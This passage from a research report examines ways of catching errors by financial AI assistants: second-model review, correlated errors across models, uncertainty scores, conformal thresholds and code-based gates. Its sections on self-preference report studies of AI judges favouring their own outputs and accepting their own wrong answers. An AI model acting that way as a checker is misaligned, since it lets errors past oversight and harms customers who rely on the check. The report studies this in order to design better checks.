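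This is plausible, but a phrase count is weak evidence that any checking took place, and the families differ in other ways. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a model that gets more answers right leaves less room for improvement. Arithmetic cannot explain why the stronger models accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, but a strong model's remaining errors may be hard for any checker to spot. Separating these possibilities requires giving every checker the same wrong answers, as a study of medical images described below does.

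As with self-correction, the type of problem mattered. Checks helped more with maths and logic than with factual recall. A second model is therefore more likely to help with checking a repayment schedule than with checking this year's pension allowance, unless it can look the allowance up.

None of the nine sets covered finance, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). A firm that uses a large commercial model can follow the study's advice to try a checker from another family, but it can't use the results to estimate how much that will help.

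### Fresh sessions and second models

A simpler way to get some independence is a fresh-session review, in which the same model reviews the answer in a new conversation that does not contain the original exchange. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared this with cross-model review on ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 generated this material. Each item contained five planted errors, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing function, for a total of 150. Song ran ten kinds of review three times on every item, for a total of 900 sessions.

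The scores below combine the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its reported defects that matched a planted error. A perfect reviewer would score 100.

| Reviewer in a new session | Given only the document or program | Also given the original request |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (cheap) | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0 | 26.8 |
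| GPT-5.4 (top-tier) | 32.1 | 32.3 |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over the same model in a fresh session was not statistically significant. The cheap reviewer was no better than the same model. The fresh session itself did not help much either, as the same model scored 27.1 when it reviewed its work in the original conversation. Asking the assistant to look again in that conversation for anything it had missed made the review worse, lowering the score to 21.7. This repeat pass was the only review that differed significantly from the fresh-session review.

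Song found a clearer benefit from combining reviewers. One fresh-session review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews by the same model found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference has a statistical range of 6.7 to 22.0 points. But on the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which was not a significant difference. The improvement could therefore come from using a better reviewer instead of a different one. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

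The kind of document seemed to matter. Every cross-model review outscored every same-model review on the tutorials, but the same model in a fresh session did best on the programs. A suitability report is more like a tutorial than a program, so a different model might check it better, but Song did not test these differences for significance.

A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of 1,995 cross-model false alarms to such gaps, mostly cases where the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. Similarly, a financial checker trained before the latest Budget might reject a correct new tax rate.

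There are several reasons to treat the 56.7% cautiously:

- It comes from the first of three runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and same-model pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%, so both headline figures are the best of their kind.
- Software matched the reported defects to the planted errors, partly by looking for Korean keywords. In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, so the software may have missed some of their correct findings.
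- Song excluded one run of same-conversation reviews, because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. Song also excluded 14 failed calls and describes the remaining same-model records as unverified.
- The paper is a single-author preprint without formal peer review.

Song also ran the comparison on another group's published data, which covered 900 answers by older models. The mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more of the faulty answers than two same-model reviews did, a difference that could easily be chance. So the evidence for mixing reviewers comes mainly from one small experiment, though there is a plausible mechanism for its result.

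### Do models favour their own work?

One common argument for a separate checker is that models favor their own writing, a bias researchers call self-preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 choose between summaries of news articles. Each model tended to prefer its own summaries to those by people or the other models. Better writing cannot fully explain this, because when two models each prefer their own summary of the same article, they cannot both be picking the better one.

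Panickssery and colleagues also found that GPT-4 could identify its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose or fell accordingly. In one of the two sets of articles, swapping the labels showing who wrote each summary reversed the preference of both GPT models. These results suggested that models prefer their own text because they recognise it.

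Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that such tests confuse bias with poor judgement. A model that has answered a question wrongly may choose its own answer over a correct one because it is biased, or because it still does not know which is right. To separate the two causes, the researchers replaced the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the model chooses that answer just as often, it is a bad judge of that question but does not favour its own work.

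Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded this baseline. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, the effect disappeared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose a summary that GPT-5 had judged inferior if they had written it themselves than if another model had.

Some self-preference remained, often in larger models. On a test of general and academic knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65.4% chance of being the better one, 23.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. This result comes from only 58 questions, but it is a reason not to assume that a larger model will judge its own answers more fairly.

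A model could also show bias by rejecting valid corrections to its own draft. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this on 85 drafts by four mid-priced models. Every draft broke an instruction such as "use only capital letters", and software confirmed that a proposed edit would fix it. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of these edits, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference could be due to chance, and self-preference would produce the opposite pattern.

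The study is too small to be conclusive. The outside reviewers also varied widely in strictness, rejecting between 8.8% and 43.6% of the edits, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Checking whether a text is in capital letters requires far less judgment than checking whether a pension transfer suits a client.

In the medical study, *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged their own and one another's wrong answers in fresh sessions without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even after the researchers adjusted for some models being more lenient and some errors being more convincing. The odds of acceptance were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high for a model's own errors. A checker that accepts half of other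 models' wrong answers would therefore accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and 90% at the high end.

Self-checking in a fresh session performed badly overall. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers.

Recognising its own writing is probably not the main reason a model accepts its own errors. When Jin and colleagues hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again, it repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of the cases where it had been wrong. A model that would make the same mistake again is likely to accept it, whoever wrote it. This also helps reconcile the studies. Roytburg and colleagues measured favouritism between two answers and found little. Jin and colleagues measured how often wrong answers get through, which is what a firm cares about, and found that a model is poor at catching its own errors even without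 favouritism.

If that is right, concealing the author of a draft will do little to improve a self-check. Jin and colleagues had more success by narrowing the question. In their method, the model answers again without seeing the first answer. The difference between the two answers is turned into a neutral question about the image, which goes to a fresh session that sees neither answer. That session's observation decides whether the first answer stands. This reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that judged independently of the proposed answer.

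For the loan, the neutral question would be whether the agreement charges interest on the original sum or on the remaining balance. The fresh session would answer from the agreement, without seeing £193.33 or £216.67. Jin and colleagues used a single model, but a different model might supply a rival answer more often. None of these studies tested the method on financial documents, and their models were far smaller than the ones behind leading assistants.

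### Different companies, the same mistakes

A second model helps only with errors it does not share with the first. The two chatbots that missed the false ISA allowance in the Which? test, ChatGPT and Copilot, both ran largely on OpenAI models at the time. A firm that used one to check the other might not have had an independent check.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared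 with 13% for random picking.

Models from the same company shared more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Accuracy was the stronger influence on the first leaderboard, where a typical step up in one model's accuracy went with a rise of about 5.5 points in shared errors, compared with 2.2 points for having the same maker. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

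This is a problem for a firm because the two models it most wants to buy are the best ones. Suppose an assistant and its checker each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong, and the firm releases an answer only when the two agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about ten questions. If each chose at random among three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on about three of those ten. But suppose the checker is wrong on half of the questions the assistant gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The firm then releases 30 wrong answers, about ten times as many as it expected. The check still stops 70 of the assistant's 100 errors, but a risk assessment that assumed independence would greatly underestimate how many get through.

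Adding more models does not solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth is:

effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the formula gives about 3.5 independent judges, which matches their estimate. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.1 independent ones, and finds that their combined verdict was not meaningfully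 better than the best single judge's.

Those panels did not judge financial advice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) may be a closer comparison, because questions about tax and pensions also depend on one country's rules. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

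Shared errors also distort the measured error rate. If a firm has a second model mark the assistant's answers, that model will pass wrong answers that it would also have given. Kim and colleagues found that each model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. A firm therefore needs some answers marked by people, or checked against official records, before it can trust an error rate produced by a model.

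Using a different model can still be useful. In Song's experiment, sessions with different models shared 37% to 46% of their findings, compared with 52% to 62% for two sessions with the same model.

### Choosing the second model

A high score on general tests is a poor basis for choosing a checker. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B questions that contained a misleading hint, such as a claim that experts favoured a particular option. A second model then read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer. Of the models tested alone, Kimi-K2.5 was the most accurate when the hint was a false appeal to experts, getting 82.0% right. When it reviewed Qwen's reasoning, it got only 50.0% right, so adding it as a checker made the system less accurate than Qwen alone, which scored 66.5%.

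The best reviewer also depended on the type of hint. GPT-4o was the strongest against false appeals to experts and to majority opinion. But when the user stated a preference for a wrong answer, GPT-4o lowered accuracy slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%, while GLM-5 raised it to 89.0%. Some customers will say what they hope to hear, so for a customer-facing assistant this condition is probably the one to test first.

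Wang and colleagues let the second model replace the answer. As with self-checks, a firm can limit the damage from a bad reviewer by allowing it only to accept or reject the answer.

The most informative test uses the assistant's own past mistakes. The firm mixes answers it knows are wrong with correct ones and counts how many of each a candidate checker accepts. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) takes a similar approach to panels of checkers, giving less weight to those whose behaviour closely follows that of the model under review. A modest model that rejects most of the assistant's known errors is a more useful checker than a highly regarded one that accepts them. The firm has to repeat the test whenever it changes either model, because the result applies only to the pair it tested.

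## Can a model's uncertainty show when to withhold an answer?

A second model usually accepts or rejects an answer. A confidence measure instead gives the answer a score, and the firm sets the minimum score below which the system withholds it. These scores separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, so they can help a firm choose which answers to review first. But a model that makes the same mistake every time looks confident, and many errors in tests on financial questions were of this kind.

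### Three measures of confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. *Double-Calibration* (2026) notes that this method has little overhead and is easy to add to an existing system. But the model predicts the percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that the percentage matches how often the model is right.

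The second measure uses the probability that a model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. The model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the four tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, multiplying them gives a probability of about 0.62 for the whole answer. Every extra token lowers this probability, so developers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities to avoid penalising long answers. Some use only the tokens in the answer's final number.

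Word probabilities have two drawbacks: some suppliers do not release them, and the probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. For example, a model may assign almost all its probability to answers that give the payment as £193.33, but split it between "You would pay £193.33 a month" and "The monthly payment is £193.33".

A related self-verification method, called P(True), prompts the model to classify its own answer as true or false and records the probability the model gives to "True" as a score, instead of a verdict.

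The third measure is self-consistency, the share of answers that match when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. The answers can differ because models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero, a model will almost always repeat itself, so high self-consistency is not evidence that the answer is correct. A firm that changes the temperature has to measure again how well self-consistency predicts errors.

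*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applies the idea to longer text. According to *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), the system generates several more responses to the same request and scores how consistent they are with the main one. If a draft letter gives a pension charge of 0.4% and the other drafts give different charges, the sentence stating the charge gets a poor score. The method needs no outside source and works with any model. The original evidence came from 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about individual people, and the most accurate version needed a lot of computation.

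### Ten answers to the loan question

Counting matches is harder when answers are sentences, because two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure for this called semantic entropy. The system generates several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Two answers go in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other.

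The formula for the spread is:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. Suppose an assistant answers the loan question ten times, and seven answers say £193.33 while three say £216.67:

entropy = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, 0.33 if they split nine to one, and 2.30 if all ten were different. It would also be 0.61 if seven answers gave the wrong figure, £216.67, and three gave the right one, because entropy measures how much the answers differ, not which are right.

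This version uses only counts. A fuller version weights the groups by word probabilities, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the two performed similarly. They tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models, all now old. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning.

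The grouping step can cause false alarms. In one example, some answers gave the exact date a television service launched and others gave only the year. The system put them in separate groups and treated a correct answer as doubtful. A financial assistant that sometimes writes "£193.33" and sometimes "about £193" could trigger the same error, so the firm needs a rule for how close two figures must be to count as the same.

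Long documents take much more work to check. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and generated three new answers to each question. With this method, a suitability report with 40 claims and two questions per claim would need 240 extra answers.

### Turning a score into a decision

A firm turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold. The assistant might answer if at least nine of ten attempts agree and otherwise escalate the question to a person. It could also ask the customer for more information when the attempts fall into two groups that reflect different readings of the question. If the customer wrote only "a 6% loan" and the answers split between £193.33 and £216.67, the assistant could ask how the lender charges interest. If the customer had already specified "compounded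 monthly", the assistant should escalate instead.

A stricter threshold usually reduces both the share of questions answered and the number of wrong answers released. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a test of the open model Qwen3-14B on maths problems. At one setting, the system answered 39% of the problems and got 37 of 39 right. At a slightly looser setting, it got 38 of 41 right. The stricter setting released one fewer wrong answer and one fewer right one, a difference too small to show which setting is better.

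The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If a wrong answer costs £200 on average and a review costs £10, it makes sense to release an answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 5%. If a mistaken action on an account costs £2,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

An uncertainty threshold is valid only for the model on which the firm set it, just as the results of testing a second model apply only to that model. In *FinVerBench*, the share of sound financial statements that models wrongly flagged ranged from none to almost all, with large differences even within model families.

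### Does 90% confidence mean 90% right?

The cost rule works only if a score can serve as a probability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers by confidence, divide them into groups and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ICBCBench*, used this formula, with ten answers in each group:

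calibration error = √(average over groups of (accuracy − average confidence)²)

In April 2026 they put 80 public financial questions to 19 systems, most of which could search the web. The errors were very large:

| System | Right answers | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.5% | 39 |
| GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw agent framework | 58.8% | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5% | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17.5% | 76 |
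| Tongyi DeepResearch | 3.8% | 88 |

Tongyi DeepResearch had very low accuracy and a calibration error of 88 points, so it must have stated a confidence of around 90% on most questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the smallest calibration error of the 19 systems but still got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, so being better calibrated than other systems does not mean a system is accurate.

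The test probably overstates how overconfident these systems would be with ordinary customers. Writers had to make a draft question harder whenever more than one language model solved it, so the final set favours questions that models get wrong. The small groups also add noise. With ten answers per group, even a perfectly calibrated system would typically show an error of about 13 to 16 percentage points when its confidence was between 20% and 80%.

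Calibration error cannot establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the confidence of the worst systems is essentially unrelated to whether they are right. A system that stated 99% for every right answer and 90% for every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 95% would separate all its right answers from its wrong ones. A firm can correct such overconfidence by checking past answers and replacing each stated percentage with the share of answers at that percentage that were right. If the model states 95% for everything, this correction assigns its average accuracy to every answer, so the firm still cannot tell which answers to withhold.

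Overconfidence is especially costly for an assistant that trades. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) argues that a model only slightly better than chance will lose money over time if it is consistently overconfident and sizes its bets by that confidence. Under the Kelly criterion, a common rule for sizing bets, a trader stakes 2p − 1 of the available money on an even-money bet with a probability p of winning. A model that wins 52% of the time but states 70% would stake 40% of its money each time and lose about 7% of its capital per bet over the long run. If it stated 52%, it would stake 4% and its capital would grow slightly. The paper's own trial covered only 33 forecasts on one trading day, so it adds little to the mathematical argument.

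### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction sets a score threshold with a statistical guarantee, and it does not require the scores to be well calibrated. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses it to flag sentences that their cited sources do not support, and a firm could use the same procedure to flag wrong answers.

Suppose the firm has 99 past answers that experts marked as wrong, and it wants to catch at least 90% of future wrong answers. It gives each of the 99 a confidence score and sorts them from lowest to highest. The position of the threshold is:

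k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of wrong answers in the sample and α is the share of wrong answers the firm will tolerate missing. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the system withholds any answer that scores no higher than the 90th on the list. A new wrong answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the 99 old ones, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling in the first 90.

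The guarantee is an average over all wrong answers, so the system might meet it while catching 98% of wrong mortgage answers but only 60% of wrong pension answers. It also doesn't limit the share of released answers that are wrong. If an assistant gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and the system catches 180 of them, it releases the other 20. Those 20 make up 2.6% of released answers if the system also withholds 40 correct ones, and 6.3% if it withholds 500.

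*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) explains that many other conformal methods produce a set of answers that contains an acceptable one with a chosen probability. A set such as "£193.33 or £216.67" may contain the right payment 90% of the time, but a customer needs one figure. The paper's own method is designed to control the error rate among the answers the system releases, which is closer to what a bank would want to promise. A firm that buys a system with a "90% guarantee" should find out which rate the 90% refers to.

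All these guarantees assume that the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new product or a marketing campaign that brings in customers with more complicated finances breaks this assumption. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested changes in the mix of subgroups. On average, the standard method stayed close to its target for catching false statements, but its results varied more across mixes than those of an adjusted method.

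One remedy gives more weight to the past questions that most resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) found that this came closer to the promised coverage than the standard method on a broad test of academic knowledge. This weighting would not help much when a tax rate changes, because customers will ask the same questions as before, but an answer that was right before the change may now be wrong.

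Another approach keeps adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests such methods on questions that switch between two general-knowledge collections. A bank would find this harder, because it may not learn for months that an answer about a pension deadline was wrong.

### Errors that every attempt repeats

A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so checking whether its attempts agree can miss errors even when the threshold is well set. *VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 250 well-posed finance questions five times each. At the loosest threshold, the system answered 222 questions and got 20 wrong. At the strictest, which required all five attempts to agree, it answered 210 and got 16 wrong. The stricter rule withheld four wrong answers and eight right ones.

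Repeated answers were unanimous on 210 of the 250 questions (84%), and 92.4% of those unanimous answers were correct. VerifiQuant, which selects a prewritten formula and checks the inputs before code does the calculation, also answered 84% of the questions and got 96.7% of them right, with seven wrong answers. The comparison somewhat favours VerifiQuant, because its library contained the formula for every question and the repeated answers had no such help. Even so, a threshold on agreement can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones among those 210 questions, because all of them have the same level of agreement.

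Taking more samples would reveal some hidden disagreement, but not if the model gives the same answer every time. An answer that a model gives 95% of the time has a 77% chance of appearing in all five of five attempts, but only a 21% chance of appearing in all 30 of 30.

A conformal threshold would not solve this problem either. Of the 20 wrong answers at the loosest setting, 16 were unanimous. To guarantee catching 90% of errors like these, the rule would have to withhold even unanimous answers, which means withholding every answer.

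In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) found many unanimous errors in a larger test. Three small open models answered about 6,100 questions that required calculations from company filings, and Wang compared each answer with eight further attempts.

| Model | Right overall | Unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 82% | 23% | 62% |
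| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% | 72% | about 20% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 36% | 15% | 13% |

Checking whether answers agreed was least effective at catching the most accurate model's errors. On a second set of questions, which were shorter and often needed less calculation, unanimous wrong answers made up only 4% to 7% of all answers.

The other measures also did poorly on the unanimous answers. The best AUROC scores from word probabilities and P(True) were between 0.55 and 0.63. For comparison, in a pilot that included all answers, a classifier scored about 0.63 using the internal signals of an untrained model with random weights, which reflect only surface features of the text.

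*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that models repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. The low scores follow largely from how the paper defined a repeated error, since identical answers have an entropy of zero. The comparison of model sizes is more informative. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones or slightly more. Switching an assistant to a larger model may therefore reduce its total errors but increase the share that an agreement check can't detect.

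Multiplication slips and invented product names will often vary between attempts. But repeating a question changes only the model's random choice of words, so an outdated tax rate or the flat-interest reading of the loan can appear in all ten attempts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

When a model repeats the same error in every sample, a different model may give another answer. Tan and colleagues tested this with open questions on science and trivia. Where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% overlap that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong and offered a short list of wrong options, whereas open questions allow many more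 wrong answers.

### Ranking answers for review

Supporters of confidence measures could reply that a score can be useful without guaranteeing that any answer is correct. If a firm can review only some answers, even a weak ranking by confidence is a better way to choose them than picking at random.

Wang measured this benefit for Qwen3-8B, assuming that staff review 20% of its answers. Reviewing a random 20% would catch 20% of the errors. Reviewing the answers with the lowest P(True) scores catches 37%, and using a trained combination of P(True) and word probabilities catches 38%. In a batch of 1,000 answers with about 300 errors, reviewers using P(True) would catch about 111 errors instead of 60. About 190 of the 800 unreviewed answers (24%) would still be wrong.

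Wang did better with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals as it writes. The probe caught 45% of the errors with the same number of reviews, and it scored 0.68 to 0.77 on the unanimous answers, where the other measures were weakest. But to use a probe, a firm must run the model itself and have marked answers to similar questions for training. A probe trained on one of Wang's two sets of financial questions lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC on the other.

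Word probabilities take little extra computation because the model produces them anyway, and P(True) needs only one short extra call. Generating repeated answers takes more. In Ko and colleagues' timings, five attempts took 38.1 seconds per question, while their full system took 12.2 seconds.

*FinAbstain* (Torres, Cheng and Huang, 2026) proposes combining agreement among a model's repeated answers with outside evidence, such as whether the retrieved documents are relevant or contradict one another. The paper presents its results only as an illustration, but outside evidence can catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as an outdated tax rate that a retrieved document contradicts.

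A firm that reviews only low-scoring answers will miss wrong answers that scored high because they were unanimous. It should therefore also review a random sample of the highest-scoring answers.

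## Which errors can code and records catch?

Code and records can catch some mistakes that a model repeats every time, because such a mistake may still break a fixed rule or contradict a company filing, a tariff or an account entry. These checks are very good at catching arithmetic errors and broken limits. They are worse at catching a wrong formula or a figure taken from the wrong place, because in most systems a model still chooses the formula and finds the figures.

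### Letting software do the sums

In program-aided calculation, the model writes a short program or selects a formula, and software runs it, so the model doesn't have to predict the digits of the result. Ko and colleagues measured the benefit with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 250 finance questions they used to test VerifiQuant. When the model did the sums in its own text, it got 77.6% right and gave a wrong number on 18.0%. When it wrote programs, it got 91.2% right and gave a wrong number on 7.2%. A system that also looked up stored formulas for the model got 96.8% right, although the store contained the formula for every question. Switching to a more powerful model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped much less. It still gave a wrong number on 15.2% when it did the sums in its own text.

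A program can run perfectly and still calculate the wrong thing. For the £10,000 loan at a nominal 6%, compounded monthly, a model that assumes flat interest might write this program:

payment = (10,000 + 10,000 × 0.06 × 5) ÷ 60 = £216.67

The correct payment is £193.33, but the software will return £216.67 every time because the model chose the wrong formula. Correct execution proves only that this formula gives £216.67.

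When a firm's product record states how a loan's interest is calculated, such as compounded monthly, code can read the record and select the formula instead of leaving that choice to the model. Code can also run the month-by-month repayment test described earlier without reverting to flat interest, as a model might.

Code can catch some errors without the correct formula. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found chatbots reporting an average of two scores that was higher or lower than both, which is impossible. A one-line rule would catch this. In another case, a chatbot gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56. Recalculating the score would expose the error.

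### Deciding whether a question allows a number

A model that writes programs will often produce a number even when the question does not contain enough information for one. Ko and colleagues designed VerifiQuant to prevent this. It stores each formula in what they call a contract, which lists when the formula applies, the inputs it needs, the limits on those inputs and any conventions that could change the answer. The contract also contains the code for the calculation. A question about the loan would pass through six gates:

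1. **Scope.** A keyword search finds up to four contracts, and the model selects one or stops if none applies. A request to forecast next year's interest rates would stop here.
2. **Intent.** If the customer asks only whether a loan is "worth it", several formulas could be relevant, so the system asks which quantity she wants.
3. **Inputs.** The model copies the sum borrowed, the annual rate and the term into named fields. Code confirms that every required field has a value, and the system asks for any that are missing.
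4. **Boundaries.** Code compares the values with the contract's limits. The loan contract expects 6% as 0.06 and rejects any rate of 1.0 or more, so it catches a model that enters 6, which would mean 600% a year.
5. **Ambiguity.** The model judges whether the question settles each convention listed in the contract. If an open convention would change the calculation, the system asks the customer. If it would change only how to read the result, the system continues with a warning.
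6. **Computation.** The contract's own code calculates the payment.

Code does only part of this check, because the model still selects the contract, copies the inputs and judges the ambiguities. The ambiguity gate covers only the conventions that someone has listed. Ko and colleagues describe a loan contract that lists the confusion between decimals and percentages. If nobody has added flat interest to the list, a customer who writes only "a 6% loan" may get an answer of £193.33 without being asked how the lender charges interest.

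The system logs the contract, the inputs and the result of each gate, so a reviewer can rerun the code steps and get the same results. The model's steps are less repeatable. Two identical runs gave different diagnoses for 10 of 80 test questions.

### What the gates stopped

Ko and colleagues tested the gates with 80 trap questions, 20 of each type. Each trap was an ordinary question altered so that it no longer had a valid answer. The table shows the share of traps for which each system still produced a number. All three systems used the same model and stored formulas.

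| Type of trap | Program, no checks | Program, with the checks described in one prompt | VerifiQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Value outside a limit | 90% | 30% | 8.3% |
| Convention left open | 95% | 80% | 21.7% |
| Request outside the system's scope | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| All traps | 48.8% | 27.5% | 10.4% |

In one trap, the researchers changed a share's opening price from $150 to $2.50 and left the closing price at $165. The other two systems reported a weekly gain of 6,500%. VerifiQuant stopped because the contract rejects price changes of more than 200%.

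VerifiQuant's 10% on missing inputs comes from two faulty traps, in which the missing value had a legitimate default. More importantly, the researchers built the traps from the contracts' rules, so the test measures how well the gates enforce those rules, but not how often real customers ask questions that break them.

To test whether VerifiQuant leads because it enforces the rules with code, Ko and colleagues built two more systems that split the single prompt into five steps, each with its own call to the model. One of these systems also gave the model the contract's rules as text.

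| System | Number given on traps | Ordinary questions answered | Ordinary questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, no checks | 48.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Checks in one prompt | 27.5% | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| Checks in five prompts | 15.8% | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Checks in five prompts, with the contract's rules | 8.8% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| VerifiQuant | 10.4% | 84.0% | 81.2% |

A model that read the contract's rules one step at a time did as well on the traps as VerifiQuant, so most of the protection came from written rules and separate decisions. The code mainly helped VerifiQuant answer more questions. The five-prompt system with the contract's rules left more unanswered, mostly because the programs the model wrote failed to run, whereas VerifiQuant used code the researchers had already tested. The code gates, which check inputs and boundaries, added 0.2 seconds per question, while the ambiguity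 gate, which needs another call to the model, added about six.

### The price in coverage

The gates did not improve accuracy on ordinary questions. VerifiQuant got 81.2% right, compared with 96.8% for the system with no checks. It gave wrong numbers on 2.8% of the questions, about as often as the system with no checks (2.4%) and more often than the single-prompt system (0.9%).

The value of the gates therefore depends on how many questions have no valid numerical answer. If 100 of every 1,000 questions were like the traps, the single-prompt system would give about 8 wrong numbers on the ordinary questions and 28 on the traps, while VerifiQuant would give about 25 and 10. The totals are almost the same, but VerifiQuant would answer about 97 fewer ordinary questions correctly. On these figures, it gives fewer wrong numbers only if more than about one question in ten has no valid answer. This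 break-even point is rough because VerifiQuant's 2.8% error rate on ordinary questions is based on only seven wrong answers.

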